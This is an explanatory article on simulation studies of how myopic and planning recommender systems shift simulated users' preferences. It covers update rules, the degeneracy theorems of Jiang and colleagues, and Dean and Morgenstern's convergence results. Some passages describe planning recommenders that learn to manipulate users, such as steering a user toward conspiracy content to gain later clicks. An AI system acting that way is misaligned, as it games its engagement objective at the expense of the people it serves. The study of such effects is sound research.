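# Simulation studies of preference drift under myopic and planning recommenders

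## What does it mean for a recommender to move a simulated user's preferences?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large catalogue to show a particular user, such as the next video, a playlist, or a page of news stories or products. It chooses them mostly by predicting the user's response from past behaviour. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a software package for simulating recommenders, cites a 2018 report by YouTube that 70% of its views came from recommendations, and 2016 figures that attribute 80% of hours streamed on Netflix to them.

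Many recommenders treat a user's tastes as fixed and try to estimate them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives the well-known example of matrix factorization, which fills in a table of every user's rating of every item and assumes that the true ratings never change. But what people watch and read may change their tastes, in which case the recommender influences the same tastes it is estimating. Preference drift is the change over time in the preferences themselves.

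Researchers can't observe a real user's preferences directly, so many drift studies use simulated users, whose preferences are numbers the researchers can look up at any time. The main questions are whether a recommender that maximizes only the next click still moves those numbers, and whether one that plans ahead moves them further.

### One turn of the loop

Most of the models represent a user as a preference vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each attribute an item can have. Each item has a list of the same length. The user's liking for an item is the inner product of the two lists, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If the first entry stands for comedy and the second for documentary, a user with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a liking of 0.6 for a pure comedy, (1, 0), and 0.8 for a pure documentary, (0, 1). A negative entry in the user's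 vector means the user dislikes that attribute.

At the start of each time step, the recommender scores the items by its estimate of the user's preferences and shows the user the highest-scoring ones, which are called the slate.

The user then picks from the slate according to a choice model. A common one is the conditional logit, in which the probability of picking item $j$ from slate $A$ is

$$P(j \mid A) = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{k \in A} e^{u_k}}$$

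where $u_j$ is the liking for item $j$. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, a study from Google, add a "null item" to every slate to cover the chance that the user picks nothing. If the null item has a liking of 0, the user above picks the documentary 44% of the time, the comedy 36% and nothing 20%. So the favourite item wins more often than the others, but far from always.

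Next the preferences change, by an update rule. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule in which the user moves toward items they like and away from items they dislike, in proportion to the strength of the feeling:

$$\tilde{p}_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the preference vector, $q_t$ is the item and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The model then rescales the result to length 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, one comedy takes the user from (0.60, 0.80) to about (0.64, 0.77). The user's liking for documentaries falls even though they saw none, because the rescaling lowers one attribute when the other rises. Other simulators use different rules. In *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024), each positive interaction produces a new vector that is 80% the old one and 20% the item. Ie and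 colleagues nudge the user's interest in a topic up or down at random. Researchers have to assume some such rule before they can run a simulation.

Finally, the recommender records the response and revises its estimate, which it uses to choose the next slate. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this feedback loop as a pair of coupled dynamical systems. Each system has an internal state, a rule for updating that state, and an output that becomes the other's input. The user's state is their preferences, and their output is their clicks. The recommender's state is its estimate, and its output is the slate.

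### Myopic and planning recommenders

The loop leaves open what the recommender is trying to maximize. The usual quantity is engagement, a measured response such as clicks or watch time, and the open matter is how many steps of it count. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes the total as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where each $R$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a click ten steps after the next one has about 35% of the next one's weight. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward is left, and the chapter calls such a system "myopic". Another way to limit foresight is to cut the sum off after a set number of steps, the horizon. A horizon of one step is again myopic.

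A planning recommender gives weight to later steps and is usually trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software learns by trial and reward. Ie and colleagues ran a myopic recommender and a planning one in the same simulated world, setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 for the myopic recommender and 1 for the planner. They didn't need to discount later rewards for the planner because every simulated session eventually ends.

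A recommender is myopic if its objective covers only the user's immediate response, and it can be myopic even when it has a great deal of information about its user. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates an "oracle" that is given the user's exact current interest in every item and shows the items with the highest interest. The paper compares it with an "optimal oracle", which shows the items whose appeal is rising fastest and so collects the most clicks in the long run. The first oracle is myopic because it ignores these growth rates.

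Both designs exist outside simulations. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that companies commonly train a model to predict the chance of a brief engagement, then display whatever has the highest predicted chance. It also describes work at Spotify that adds a forecast of "stickiness", or how strongly a listener's future habits will attach to an item. Directly observing whether listeners stick with a new podcast takes 60 days, which helps explain why short-term signals are so widely used.

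### Three changes that look alike

Suppose a user watches more comedy in June than in May. The user may have come to like comedy more, which is preference drift. The recommender may have raised its estimate of how much the user likes comedy, correctly or not, without the user's tastes changing. Or the slates may have held more comedy, and the user chose from them with the same tastes as before. These changes can happen together, and a click log alone is not enough to distinguish them.

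A simulator can keep a user's actual preferences separate from the recommender's estimate of them. T-RECS stores actual and predicted preferences in separate tables, and does the same for item scores. Jiang and colleagues give the user's interest and the recommender's model different symbols and update rules. This separation lets a researcher freeze the preferences and see what still changes. Lucherini and colleagues did this when they repeated an earlier simulation by Allison Chaney and colleagues. They paired similar users and measured how many items both had consumed, as a fraction of the items that either had consumed. This overlap rose much more when the recommender retrained at every step than when it trained once, so the users' behaviour grew more alike without any change in their preferences. Dean and colleagues leave models of this type out of their survey because the recommender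 can change only its estimate of the user's preferences.

A change in the mix of users can look like preference drift. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models users whose preferences are static, but the quality of recommendations affects how often mainstream and niche users arrive. The average taste on the platform can therefore shift even though no individual's preferences change.

Papers use the term "preference drift" for different things, so it does not help define a change in a user's preferences. *MEMOIR* (2026) reports a "preference drift analysis" of Amazon reviews that measures the change in the mix of categories a user engages with, the variation in the user's average rating and the share of items new to that user. These are measures of behaviour, which has other causes besides preferences. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026),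 the drift is a change in the recommended list when the system receives a cue about the user's age or gender, which can happen without any change in the user.

*SimUSER* (2025), which uses language models to play the users, shows one way to get closer to preferences that are not stored in a table. In one experiment, a recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films, and the users rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of scrolling. Their ratings of action and horror films tended to rise, mainly after 20 pages. The recommender did not choose the films in the test, so the rise could not come merely from its slates limiting what users could rate.

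### How far is far?

The simplest measure of drift is the distance from the starting point. Jiang and colleagues use the Euclidean distance between the user's current and initial interest vectors. Dean and Morgenstern use the inner product of the current and initial preference vectors, which is 1 if the preferences haven't changed and falls as the angle between the vectors grows. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) represents each user's opinion as a single number and measures how far it is from its initial value.

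This yardstick also counts changes that would have happened without the recommender. *HorizonBench* (2026) cites psychological research in which preferences shift with experience, roles and life events. The alternative is to measure the distance from natural drift, the drift that would occur without the recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) would ideally compare against a user who could see all content and choose freely among it. No such user exists, so they approximate natural drift by showing random slates. For each item the user picked under the real recommender, they calculate how much the user likes it under their actual preferences and subtract how much the user would like it under the naturally drifted ones. If those values are 0.9 and 0.3, the step adds 0.6 to the total.

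*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes a policy of doing nothing as a baseline. A system influences the user if the probabilities of the user's possible paths differ from those under that policy. This definition is cleaner, but "doing nothing" is hard to picture for a feed that must show something.

Both distances describe a single user, so researchers also measure the spread across users. A thousand users could each move by the same amount and end up in one place or at opposite poles. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) separates the variance between users' average consumption from the average variance within one user's consumption, and the same calculation works on preference vectors. Homogenization is a shrinking spread between users, while polarization is separation into distant groups or movement to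 the extremes.

### Two items, ten steps

In an invented example, a recommender shows the user one of two items, A or B, at each step. At first, the user clicks A with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.45. Each time an item is shown, its click probability rises by 0.01 for A or 0.10 for B, up to a ceiling of 0.90, whether or not the user clicks. The two probabilities serve as the preference vector. The recommender has their exact values, so there is no estimation error.

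The myopic recommender compares 0.50 with 0.45 and shows A. That raises A to 0.51 and leaves B unchanged, so it shows A again, and it continues to do so for all ten steps. The expected number of clicks is 0.50 + 0.51 + … + 0.59 = 5.45, and A ends at 0.60. A planner with a ten-step horizon always shows B. It expects 0.05 fewer clicks than the myopic recommender at the first step, but more at every later step. Its expected clicks are 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 over the first five steps and 0.90 at each of the last five, for a total of 7.75, and B ends at 0.90.

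The myopic recommender shows A to get the next click, and seeing A raises the user's liking for it as a side effect. The planner's objective rewards the drift, because the user's increased liking for B makes up for the early loss. This is why people worry that long-horizon recommenders will learn to manipulate their users.

How much foresight does it take?

| Horizon (steps) | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always B | Better plan |
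|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.00 | A |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.65 | B |
| 10 | 5.45 | 7.75 | B |

A planner that looks two steps ahead still picks A, and from three steps on it picks B. Mixing the items never beats the better of the two plans here. With an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, the planner switches from A to B at a discount factor of about $\gamma = 0.36$. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues has an example with the same three-step threshold, in which turning a user toward conspiracy content lowers reward at first and produces a net gain only from the third step.

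Whether the planner causes more drift than the myopic recommender for this user depends on the baseline. The planner has moved the user 0.45 from the starting point, and the myopic recommender has moved the user 0.10. But a recommender that picked at random would show each item about five times, which on average takes A to 0.55 and B to about 0.86. Measured from there, the planner's user is 0.07 away and the myopic recommender's user is 0.41 away. If natural drift is instead defined as what happens when the recommender shows nothing, the user stays at the starting point, and the planner again causes more drift.

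The spread between users' preferences can also change independently. Suppose a second user starts with the probabilities reversed, 0.45 for A and 0.50 for B, and the growth rates stay the same. The myopic recommender shows A to the first user and B to the second, and the distance between their preferences grows from 0.07 to 0.47. The planner shows B to both, and the distance shrinks to 0.05.

If the first user's growth rates are swapped, so that A gains 0.10 per showing and B gains 0.01, the item with the best immediate odds also grows fastest. The myopic recommender shows A each time to get the next click, and the planner shows A each time to get the most clicks over all ten showings. An observer could not tell them apart, because both get 8.00 expected clicks and leave A at 0.90. The myopic recommender follows the same rule as before but moves the user by 0.40, four times as far.

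## Does a recommender that looks only one step ahead still move preferences?

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that even myopic recommenders, which have been proposed as a safeguard against manipulation, can cause systematic and undesirable shifts in preferences. Jiang and colleagues analyse a model in which this happens, with a single user whose interests respond to clicks. Most of the model's behaviour follows from what happens to one item.

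### One item, shown repeatedly

The user has a separate interest $\mu$ in each item, which can be any number, positive for liking and negative for dislike. When the recommender shows an item, the user clicks with probability

$$\sigma(\mu) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu}}$$

which is 0.50 at an interest of 0, 0.73 at 1 and 0.99 at 5. A click raises the interest by $\delta$, and a showing without a click lowers it by $\delta$. Each item has its own $\delta$, and interest in an item changes only when the recommender shows it. The expected change per showing is therefore $\delta\,(2\sigma(\mu) - 1)$.

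For an item with $\delta = 0.01$ and an interest of 1, the interest rises by 0.01 with probability 0.73 and falls by 0.01 with probability 0.27, so the expected change is +0.0046. At an interest of −1, the expected change is −0.0046. Interest therefore tends to move away from zero, and the expected change is larger the further it is from zero. If the recommender keeps showing an item, an interest that starts at 0.1 has about an 84% chance of climbing for good, and one that starts at 1 is practically certain to.

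When $\delta$ is negative, a click lowers the interest, as it might for a listener who is getting tired of a song, and a showing without a click raises it. With $\delta = -0.01$, the expected change is −0.0046 at an interest of 1 and +0.0046 at −1, so the interest moves back toward zero from either side. It takes about 145 showings to fall from 1 to 0.5, and eventually it fluctuates around zero, mostly within 0.2.

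### When does interest run away?

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They define two versions, based on the distance between the current interests $\mu_t$ and the initial ones $\mu_0$. Interests are weakly degenerate if

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty$$

with probability 1. This means that the distance exceeds every bound at some time, though it may shrink again afterwards. Strong degeneracy replaces the limsup with an ordinary limit, so the distance has to grow past every bound and stay there. Infinite interest sounds odd, but in terms of behaviour it only means that the click probability approaches 1 or 0.

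The paper's first theorem concerns a single item that the recommender shows forever. If there is a level of interest above which the next change always has some chance of being upward, and below which it always has some chance of being downward, then, given a continuity condition, the interest is weakly degenerate. For any range from $-B$ to $B$, a long enough run of outward steps takes the interest out of the range from any point inside it. Such a run may be very unlikely, but its probability never falls below some fixed positive number, and there are endless chances for it to happen. So the interest eventually leaves the range, however large $B$ is.

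Strong degeneracy requires two further conditions, given in the second theorem. The steps must have a maximum size, and the expected change must be upward by at least a fixed amount when interest is very high and downward by at least that amount when it is very low. Random ups and downs then average out, while the expected changes accumulate. Each time the interest leaves a large enough range, it has a better than even chance of never returning, so it eventually leaves for good.

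Items with a positive $\delta$ meet all these conditions. But the paper's simulation draws each $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and the paper states that, by the second theorem, interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. That is wrong for the half of the items with a negative $\delta$, because their expected change at high interest is downward and the theorem requires it to be upward.

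The first theorem still covers these items, because an upward step is always possible, but it has little bearing on them in practice. With $\delta = -0.01$, an interest that starts at zero would need more than $10^{20}$ showings, on average, to reach 1. Weak degeneracy can therefore hold even if preferences stay about the same throughout a user's lifetime.

Other update rules can also keep interest bounded. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues analyze a deterministic rule, $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, the interest converges to $-b/k$ no matter how often the recommender shows the item. If $k$ is positive, the interest grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly $-b/k$. Jiang and colleagues argue that the user's internal dynamics determine whether interests degenerate, and that the recommender can only speed up or slow down the process. Dean and Morgenstern's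 rule rescales preferences to a fixed length, so they can't grow endlessly, and the relevant question is where they settle.

### Five recommenders and a hundred items

To compare recommenders, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and a catalogue of 100 items, with the user's initial interest in each item drawn at random between −1 and 1. At each step the recommender showed five items, and the user decided separately whether to click each one. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. The table lists the recommenders in order of drift speed, which is the distance from the initial interests divided by the number of steps.

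| Recommender, fastest drift first | How it picks the five items | Weight on later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Highest $\delta$ | Stands in for a planner |
| Oracle | Highest current interest | None |
| Thompson sampling | Highest click rate in a random draw from its current beliefs | Only through exploration |
| UCB | Highest observed click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items | Only through exploration |
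| Random | At random | None |

The Oracle is myopic but still moves preferences. Its first five items typically have interests between about 0.90 and 0.98. Around half of them have a negative $\delta$, so showing them lowers the user's interest until other items outrank them. The items with a positive $\delta$ tend to climb and keep their places, so the slate soon consists of five items that gain interest when shown. The Oracle has no information about $\delta$, but ranking by current interest still removes the items with a negative $\delta$.

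Thompson sampling and UCB ("upper confidence bound") are bandit algorithms, which have to learn click rates from users' clicks. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each item's click rate. All rates are equally likely at first, and each response shifts the distribution. At every step, the algorithm draws one value from each item's distribution and shows the five items with the highest draws. An item with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is shown again.

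UCB uses a formula instead of a random draw. Its score for item $a$ is

$$\hat{c}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log f(t)}{T_a(t)}}, \qquad f(t) = 1 + t\log^2 t$$

where $\hat{c}_t(a)$ is the share of showings that led to a click and $T_a(t)$ is the number of showings so far. At step 1,000 the bonus is about 1.47 for an item with ten showings and 0.21 for one with 500. Since no click rate can exceed 1, the rarely shown item wins. UCB also shows any item that has never appeared before it repeats the others.

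Both algorithms accept some lost clicks in order to learn, so they are not strictly myopic. But they treat click rates as fixed and ignore how showing an item affects the user. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, prove that this assumption can fail badly. In their model, each success with an item attracts more users who prefer that item. If the first few visitors happen not to like the best item, UCB lowers its estimate for that item and shows it less, so fewer users who prefer it arrive. With some positive probability, the best item never earns a reward. Their model changes the mix of visitors rather than anyone's tastes, but the algorithm makes the same mistake when tastes change. It treats a low click rate as a property of the item when its own earlier choices helped cause it.

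In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its slates to five strongly reinforced items. The random recommender also moved interests to extremes, but much more slowly. With typical values of $\delta$, and counting only items for which interest can drift without limit, the paper's formulas give long-run drift speeds of about 0.021 per step for the Optimal Oracle, 0.013 for the Oracle and 0.002 for random slates. If drift under random slates represents natural drift, the myopic Oracle makes preferences move roughly six times as fast.

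The direction of the drift also differs. The Oracle and the two bandit algorithms mainly raise interest in a few items and leave interest in the rest of the catalogue unchanged. The random recommender keeps showing items the user dislikes, so it also deepens dislikes.

The Optimal Oracle also drives some interests down. It ranks items by $\delta$, which maximizes drift but not clicks, and this undercuts the paper's statement that it maximizes long-term engagement. About half of the items with the highest $\delta$ start with an interest below zero. The user mostly ignores them, and each showing lowers the interest further on average, until they stop getting clicks. In the long run, the Optimal Oracle would get clicks in only about half of its slots, while the myopic Oracle would get them in nearly all.

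A real planner in this world would choose high-$\delta$ items that the user already likes, but it would gain little. If an item starts at an interest of 0.94, the recommender misses about 100 clicks before the user clicks almost every time with $\delta = 0.005$, and about 50 with $\delta = 0.01$. Over 5,000 showings, that is a difference of about 1%. The Optimal Oracle is also a poor stand-in for a planner because it receives the values of $\delta$, while planners in later studies have to learn by trial how users change.

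### Why a little noise speeds drift up

Real recommenders have imperfect estimates, and many add randomness on purpose to gather data. Jiang and colleagues tested how such noise affects drift by adding a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each of the Oracle's scores, for values of $\epsilon$ up to 10 and runs of 20,000 steps. A little noise made the drift faster than no noise, even though noise dilutes the focus on a few favourites. The drift slowed as the noise increased further.

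The explanation involves the paper's "surfacing assumption", which holds if, after some time, the items with runaway upward interest fill the top of the user's ranking, with the fastest-growing first. The items the user likes best are then also the ones that change the user's preferences fastest, so a myopic recommender with perfect information produces the quickest drift possible.

The noiseless Oracle usually fails to meet this assumption. Suppose the item with the highest $\delta$ starts at an interest of 0.5 and five other items stay above it. The Oracle never shows it, so its interest never changes. With a little noise, the Oracle occasionally shows it, and its interest then climbs faster than the others' until it stays in the slate without the noise.

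After that the noise hardly matters. With $\epsilon = 1$, for instance, no random draw can displace an item that leads by at least 2. Small noise therefore helps the recommender find the most reinforcing items and then lets it settle on them. Large noise keeps it showing items from the whole catalogue for much longer.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, also got mixed results from exploration. Their recommender picks items at random but favors those with higher scores. A single parameter controls how strongly it favors them, and it explores more when that parameter is set to favor them less. More exploration made the system's preference vector for the user grow faster with artificial items but more slowly with real film and song ratings. In both cases, the recommendations took longer to concentrate on items that matched the user's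 initial preferences.

Randomness has a simpler effect when there are no hidden, fast-growing items to find. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 100 users over 30 steps, with recommendations that reinforce each user's current opinion. Mixing in random content weakens this reinforcement and limits the drift toward extreme opinions, but it also reduces engagement.

Results on exposure also suggest that small amounts of random recommendation do little good. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play 200 film viewers, first with instructions to seek out unfamiliar films and then with instructions to rely on the recommender. They calculated the ratio of the number of film categories shown in the first case to the number shown in the second. A larger ratio means that viewers who try to broaden their viewing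 get more variety in return. When the researchers replaced part of each list with random films, the ratio fell slightly, reached its lowest point at about 30% replacement, and returned to its original level only near 70%. The experiment measured what users saw, not what they came to like, so it parallels the result of Jiang and colleagues but does not confirm it.

### Larger and growing catalogues

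Jiang and colleagues varied the catalogue from 10 to 10,000 items. In runs of 20,000 steps, a larger catalogue made drift faster under both oracles and slower under the random recommender and the two bandit algorithms. Drift is faster under the Optimal Oracle because a larger catalogue contains more items with an extreme $\delta$. The bandit algorithms have more items to explore. With 10,000 items and five slots, each item is shown an average of only 2.5 times in 5,000 steps, and at that point UCB had caused hardly any drift. Jiang and colleagues expect the slower drift under the bandit algorithms to be temporary, because exploration of a fixed catalogue eventually winds down.

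They therefore also compared a fixed catalogue with two that kept growing, starting with 100 items and averaging ten runs of 10,000 steps each. One grew with the square root of time and reached 600 items. The other gained five items per step, as many as the recommender showed, and passed 50,000. In these runs, they measured the largest change in the user's interest in any single item.

Both oracles kept driving interest up at every growth rate. They have the exact interest or $\delta$ of each new item, so they don't need to explore and can stay with their chosen items or switch to ones whose interest rises even faster. Under the random recommender and UCB, drift appeared to stop even with square-root growth, although UCB's curve still rose slightly. Under Thompson sampling, drift appeared to stop only with linear growth.

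"Stop" is too strong a word for the random recommender. In 10,000 steps it would show each of the original items about 500 times if the catalogue stayed fixed, 128 times with square-root growth and six times with linear growth. The last two totals keep rising without limit, but so slowly that the movement is hard to see on a chart. This fits the paper's general argument that a catalogue has to grow at least in proportion to the number of showings, or the recommender must show some items more and more often.

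This remedy depends heavily on the assumption that items are independent. In the model, a user's interest in a new horror film is unaffected by the fifty horror films shown before it. Kalimeris and colleagues criticise this assumption because real recommenders treat a reaction to one item as evidence about similar ones. They also object that the theorems assume an item is shown endlessly but don't model how a recommender would choose it. Jiang and colleagues allow "items" to mean whole categories, but a video platform rarely gets a new genre, even though it gets new videos all the time. If a user's taste for horror as a whole is drifting, adding more horror films does nothing to slow the drift.

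### When users are noisy, forgetful or partly out of reach

The user in this model always responds according to their current interests, and only the recommender changes those interests. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) relax the model. They draw $\delta$ between 0 and 0.01 at every step, so none of their items are self-correcting.

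In their first version, the user's interest at the moment of choice is off by a random amount between $-w$ and $w$, which might reflect mood or distraction. They prove that this noise does not prevent runaway interest, as long as the recommender eventually settles on a fixed set of items. At an interest of 1, noise with $w = 3$ lowers the average click probability from 0.73 to 0.65, so the expected change in interest per showing falls by about a third but is still positive. Even with $w = 10$, the click probability is 0.55. In simulations of 2,000 steps, interest grew under Thompson sampling at all noise levels, but more slowly at the higher ones. With $w = 3$, it also grew under random slates, a myopic oracle, and a recommender that explored 10% of the time.

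Their second version has more effect. At each step there is a probability $q$ that the user loses some or all of their acquired interest in an item, for example because something outside the platform has taken its place. If $s$ is the share of the interest that survives, the paper bounds the expected interest by

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta]\left(\frac{1}{(1-s)\,q} - 1\right)$$

for resets that return the user to an interest averaging zero. The mean of $\delta$ is 0.005 here. A complete reset once in 100 steps, on average, keeps the expected interest below about 0.5, which corresponds to a click probability of 0.62. A reset once in 1,000 steps allows an interest of 5 and a click probability of 0.99. So forgetting can hold drift in check even when the catalogue never grows, but only if it happens often enough. The authors leave it to future work to estimate the rate from real behaviour.

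A loop may also fail to form because people don't rely on the system enough. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated a service that estimates house prices and retrains on recent sales. With probability $p$, a buyer settles on a price near the estimate, and otherwise the house sells for the original price in the data. A second parameter, $s$, sets how far buyers stray from the estimates they use; at 0, they copy them exactly. When $p$ was high and $s$ was low, the model's measured accuracy rose toward perfection, because more and more of the data consisted of its own predictions. Khritankov suggests checking for a loop whenever $p$ could exceed 0.5 and $s$ could fall below 1. The exact limits depend on the prediction method. At $p = 0.75$, accuracy approached perfection only when $s$ was below 1.25 for a linear model and below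 0.5 for a method based on decision trees.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, give a more general condition for prediction systems of this kind. If the distribution of prediction errors stays inside an envelope that keeps narrowing, the errors shrink to zero and the system's predictions become self-confirming. If the envelope keeps widening, the errors spread without limit. In experiments on artificial data, the errors shrank to zero when everybody copied the predictions exactly, and spread when everybody used the predictions but strayed far from them. When only 10% of the new data came from predictions, the errors stayed about the same.

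These two studies concern prices and prediction errors, so their thresholds don't apply to tastes. But they reveal an assumption in the model of Jiang and colleagues, that only the slate changes what the user likes. This is equivalent to setting $p$ to 1, whereas real users also find things to watch through friends, search and other platforms.

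## Where do one user's preferences settle under greedy recommendation?

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a greedy (myopic) recommender that knows the user's preferences shows the same item forever, and the preferences converge to that item. A short algebraic proof shows this and also that the recommender would gain almost nothing by planning ahead.

The recommender shows one item per step and the user always consumes it, so there is no choice model. Every item and every preference vector has length 1. The user's liking for an item is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The update rule given earlier moves the preference vector toward a liked item or away from a disliked one, then rescales it to length 1.

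This rule is a form of biased assimilation, the tendency to accept messages one already agrees with and reject the rest. It comes from *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to advertising and political campaigns. The paper justifies the fixed length as a "budget of importance", since a person who cares more about one topic cares less about others. In its model, everyone receives the same messages and the population can split into two opposed camps. *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hązła, 2025) proves a similar split when people influence one another.

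### How fast preferences converge to one item

Suppose the recommender keeps showing item $q$, and let $c$ be the user's current liking for it. The preference vector has a part of length $|c|$ along the item and a part of length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ at right angles to it. The update multiplies the first part by $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and leaves the second part alone. Rescaling changes both parts in the same proportion, so the second part divided by the first shrinks by a factor of exactly $1+\eta$. The square of that ratio is $(1-c^2)/c^2$, or $c^{-2}-1$. After $t$ showings,

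$$c_t^{-2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\,\left(c_0^{-2} - 1\right)$$

This exponent matches the paper's proof. The proposition itself prints $-t$ instead of $-2t$, which would make convergence take twice as long.

With $\eta = 0.1$, a starting liking of 0.5 rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty, as $c^{-2}-1$ falls from 3 to about 0.446 and then 0.066.

| Liking at the start | After 10 showings | After 20 | After 50 | After 100 |
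|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.76 | −1.00 |

The user in the last row starts almost indifferent and ends up at the opposite pole, $-q$, because multiplying $c$ by $1+\eta$ never changes its sign. Two users with likings of 0.01 and −0.01 can have preferences about one degree apart and end up at opposite poles. A liking of exactly zero is a fixed point because the item then has no effect, but it is unstable.

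Experiments give little support to the idea that people move away from what they dislike. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, told 89 students another person's opinion on an issue and then asked for their own again. Over 617 exchanges, the students on average moved toward the other opinion, and they moved further when the initial disagreement was larger. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments. One, on gun control with 2,122 Americans, used materials modelled on a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same evidence and moved further apart. The groups most likely to resist the information did not move against it on average in any of the three experiments, although some individuals may have. Both papers measured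 opinions after brief exposure, not tastes after hundreds of videos, but they still make the last row of the table less believable than the first two.

Dean and Morgenstern also consider users who become harder to influence over time. If the step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the ratio of the two parts after $t$ showings is $1/(t+1)$ of its initial value. The preferences still converge to the item, but no longer exponentially fast.

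### Why a greedy recommender never switches

Suppose the user likes item $q$ at least as much as any other item, so the recommender shows it, and suppose this liking, $c$, is positive. Before rescaling, showing $q$ adds $\eta c$ to the liking for $q$ and $\eta c\,(q^\top q')$ to the liking for any other item $q'$. Two different items of length 1 have an inner product below 1, so $q'$ gains less than $q$. Rescaling divides every liking by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. So $q$ still ranks first, and by the same argument the recommender shows it at every later step.

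Suppose the earlier user, with preferences of 0.60 for comedy and 0.80 for documentaries, has a catalogue of one pure comedy and one pure documentary. The greedy recommender shows the documentary, and after 20 showings the preferences are about (0.11, 0.99). The liking for comedy again falls only because of the rescaling. Without rescaling, it would stay at 0.60 while the liking for documentaries grew without limit, though the preference vector would still point in the same direction.

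The steps above still work if the pull isn't proportional to the liking but has the same sign. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the rule in this way. The argument also doesn't depend on the doubtful claim about disliked items, because a greedy recommender shows a disliked item only if the user dislikes the whole catalogue. In that case the recommender can switch items, since each showing makes the user like the item less and another may overtake it.

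Each user who likes something in the catalogue therefore ends up at the item closest to their initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse", because users who start near the same item lose their differences.

The drift is complete because nothing in the model pulls the user back. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), the user also has fixed "inherent" preferences that keep influencing the current ones, and can reject the recommendations and find something elsewhere. The paper gives conditions under which preferences settle at a stationary point that depends on both the inherent preferences and what the recommender shows.

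### What could a planner gain?

Dean and Morgenstern measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the user's ratings fall short of the maximum. A rating here equals the user's liking for the item, so the maximum is 1 per step and the regret over $T$ steps is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (1 - c_t)$$

Since $1 - c_t$ is never more than $c_t^{-2} - 1$ when the liking is positive, the convergence law turns the regret into a geometric series with a finite sum:

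$$R(T) \le \frac{(1+\eta)^2}{\eta^2 + 2\eta}\,\left(c_0^{-2} - 1\right)$$

This bound is again the version in the proof, because the proposition misprints the constant. For $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting liking of 0.5, the bound is 17.3. The actual shortfalls add up to only about 4.5, of which 3.4 comes from the first ten steps.

No planner can get more than 1 per step either, so over 1,000 steps it could beat the greedy recommender by at most 4.5 points, or less than half a percent. Even with a poor first item, one the user likes at only 0.1, the greedy recommender's total shortfall is about 18 points, however long it runs.

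In the earlier two-item example, a planner gained a great deal by passing over the item with the best immediate odds, because the other item's appeal grew ten times as fast. Here planning gains little, because every item follows the same growth law and can eventually earn the same top rating. The gain would not stay small in a model where some kinds of content are more habit-forming than others.

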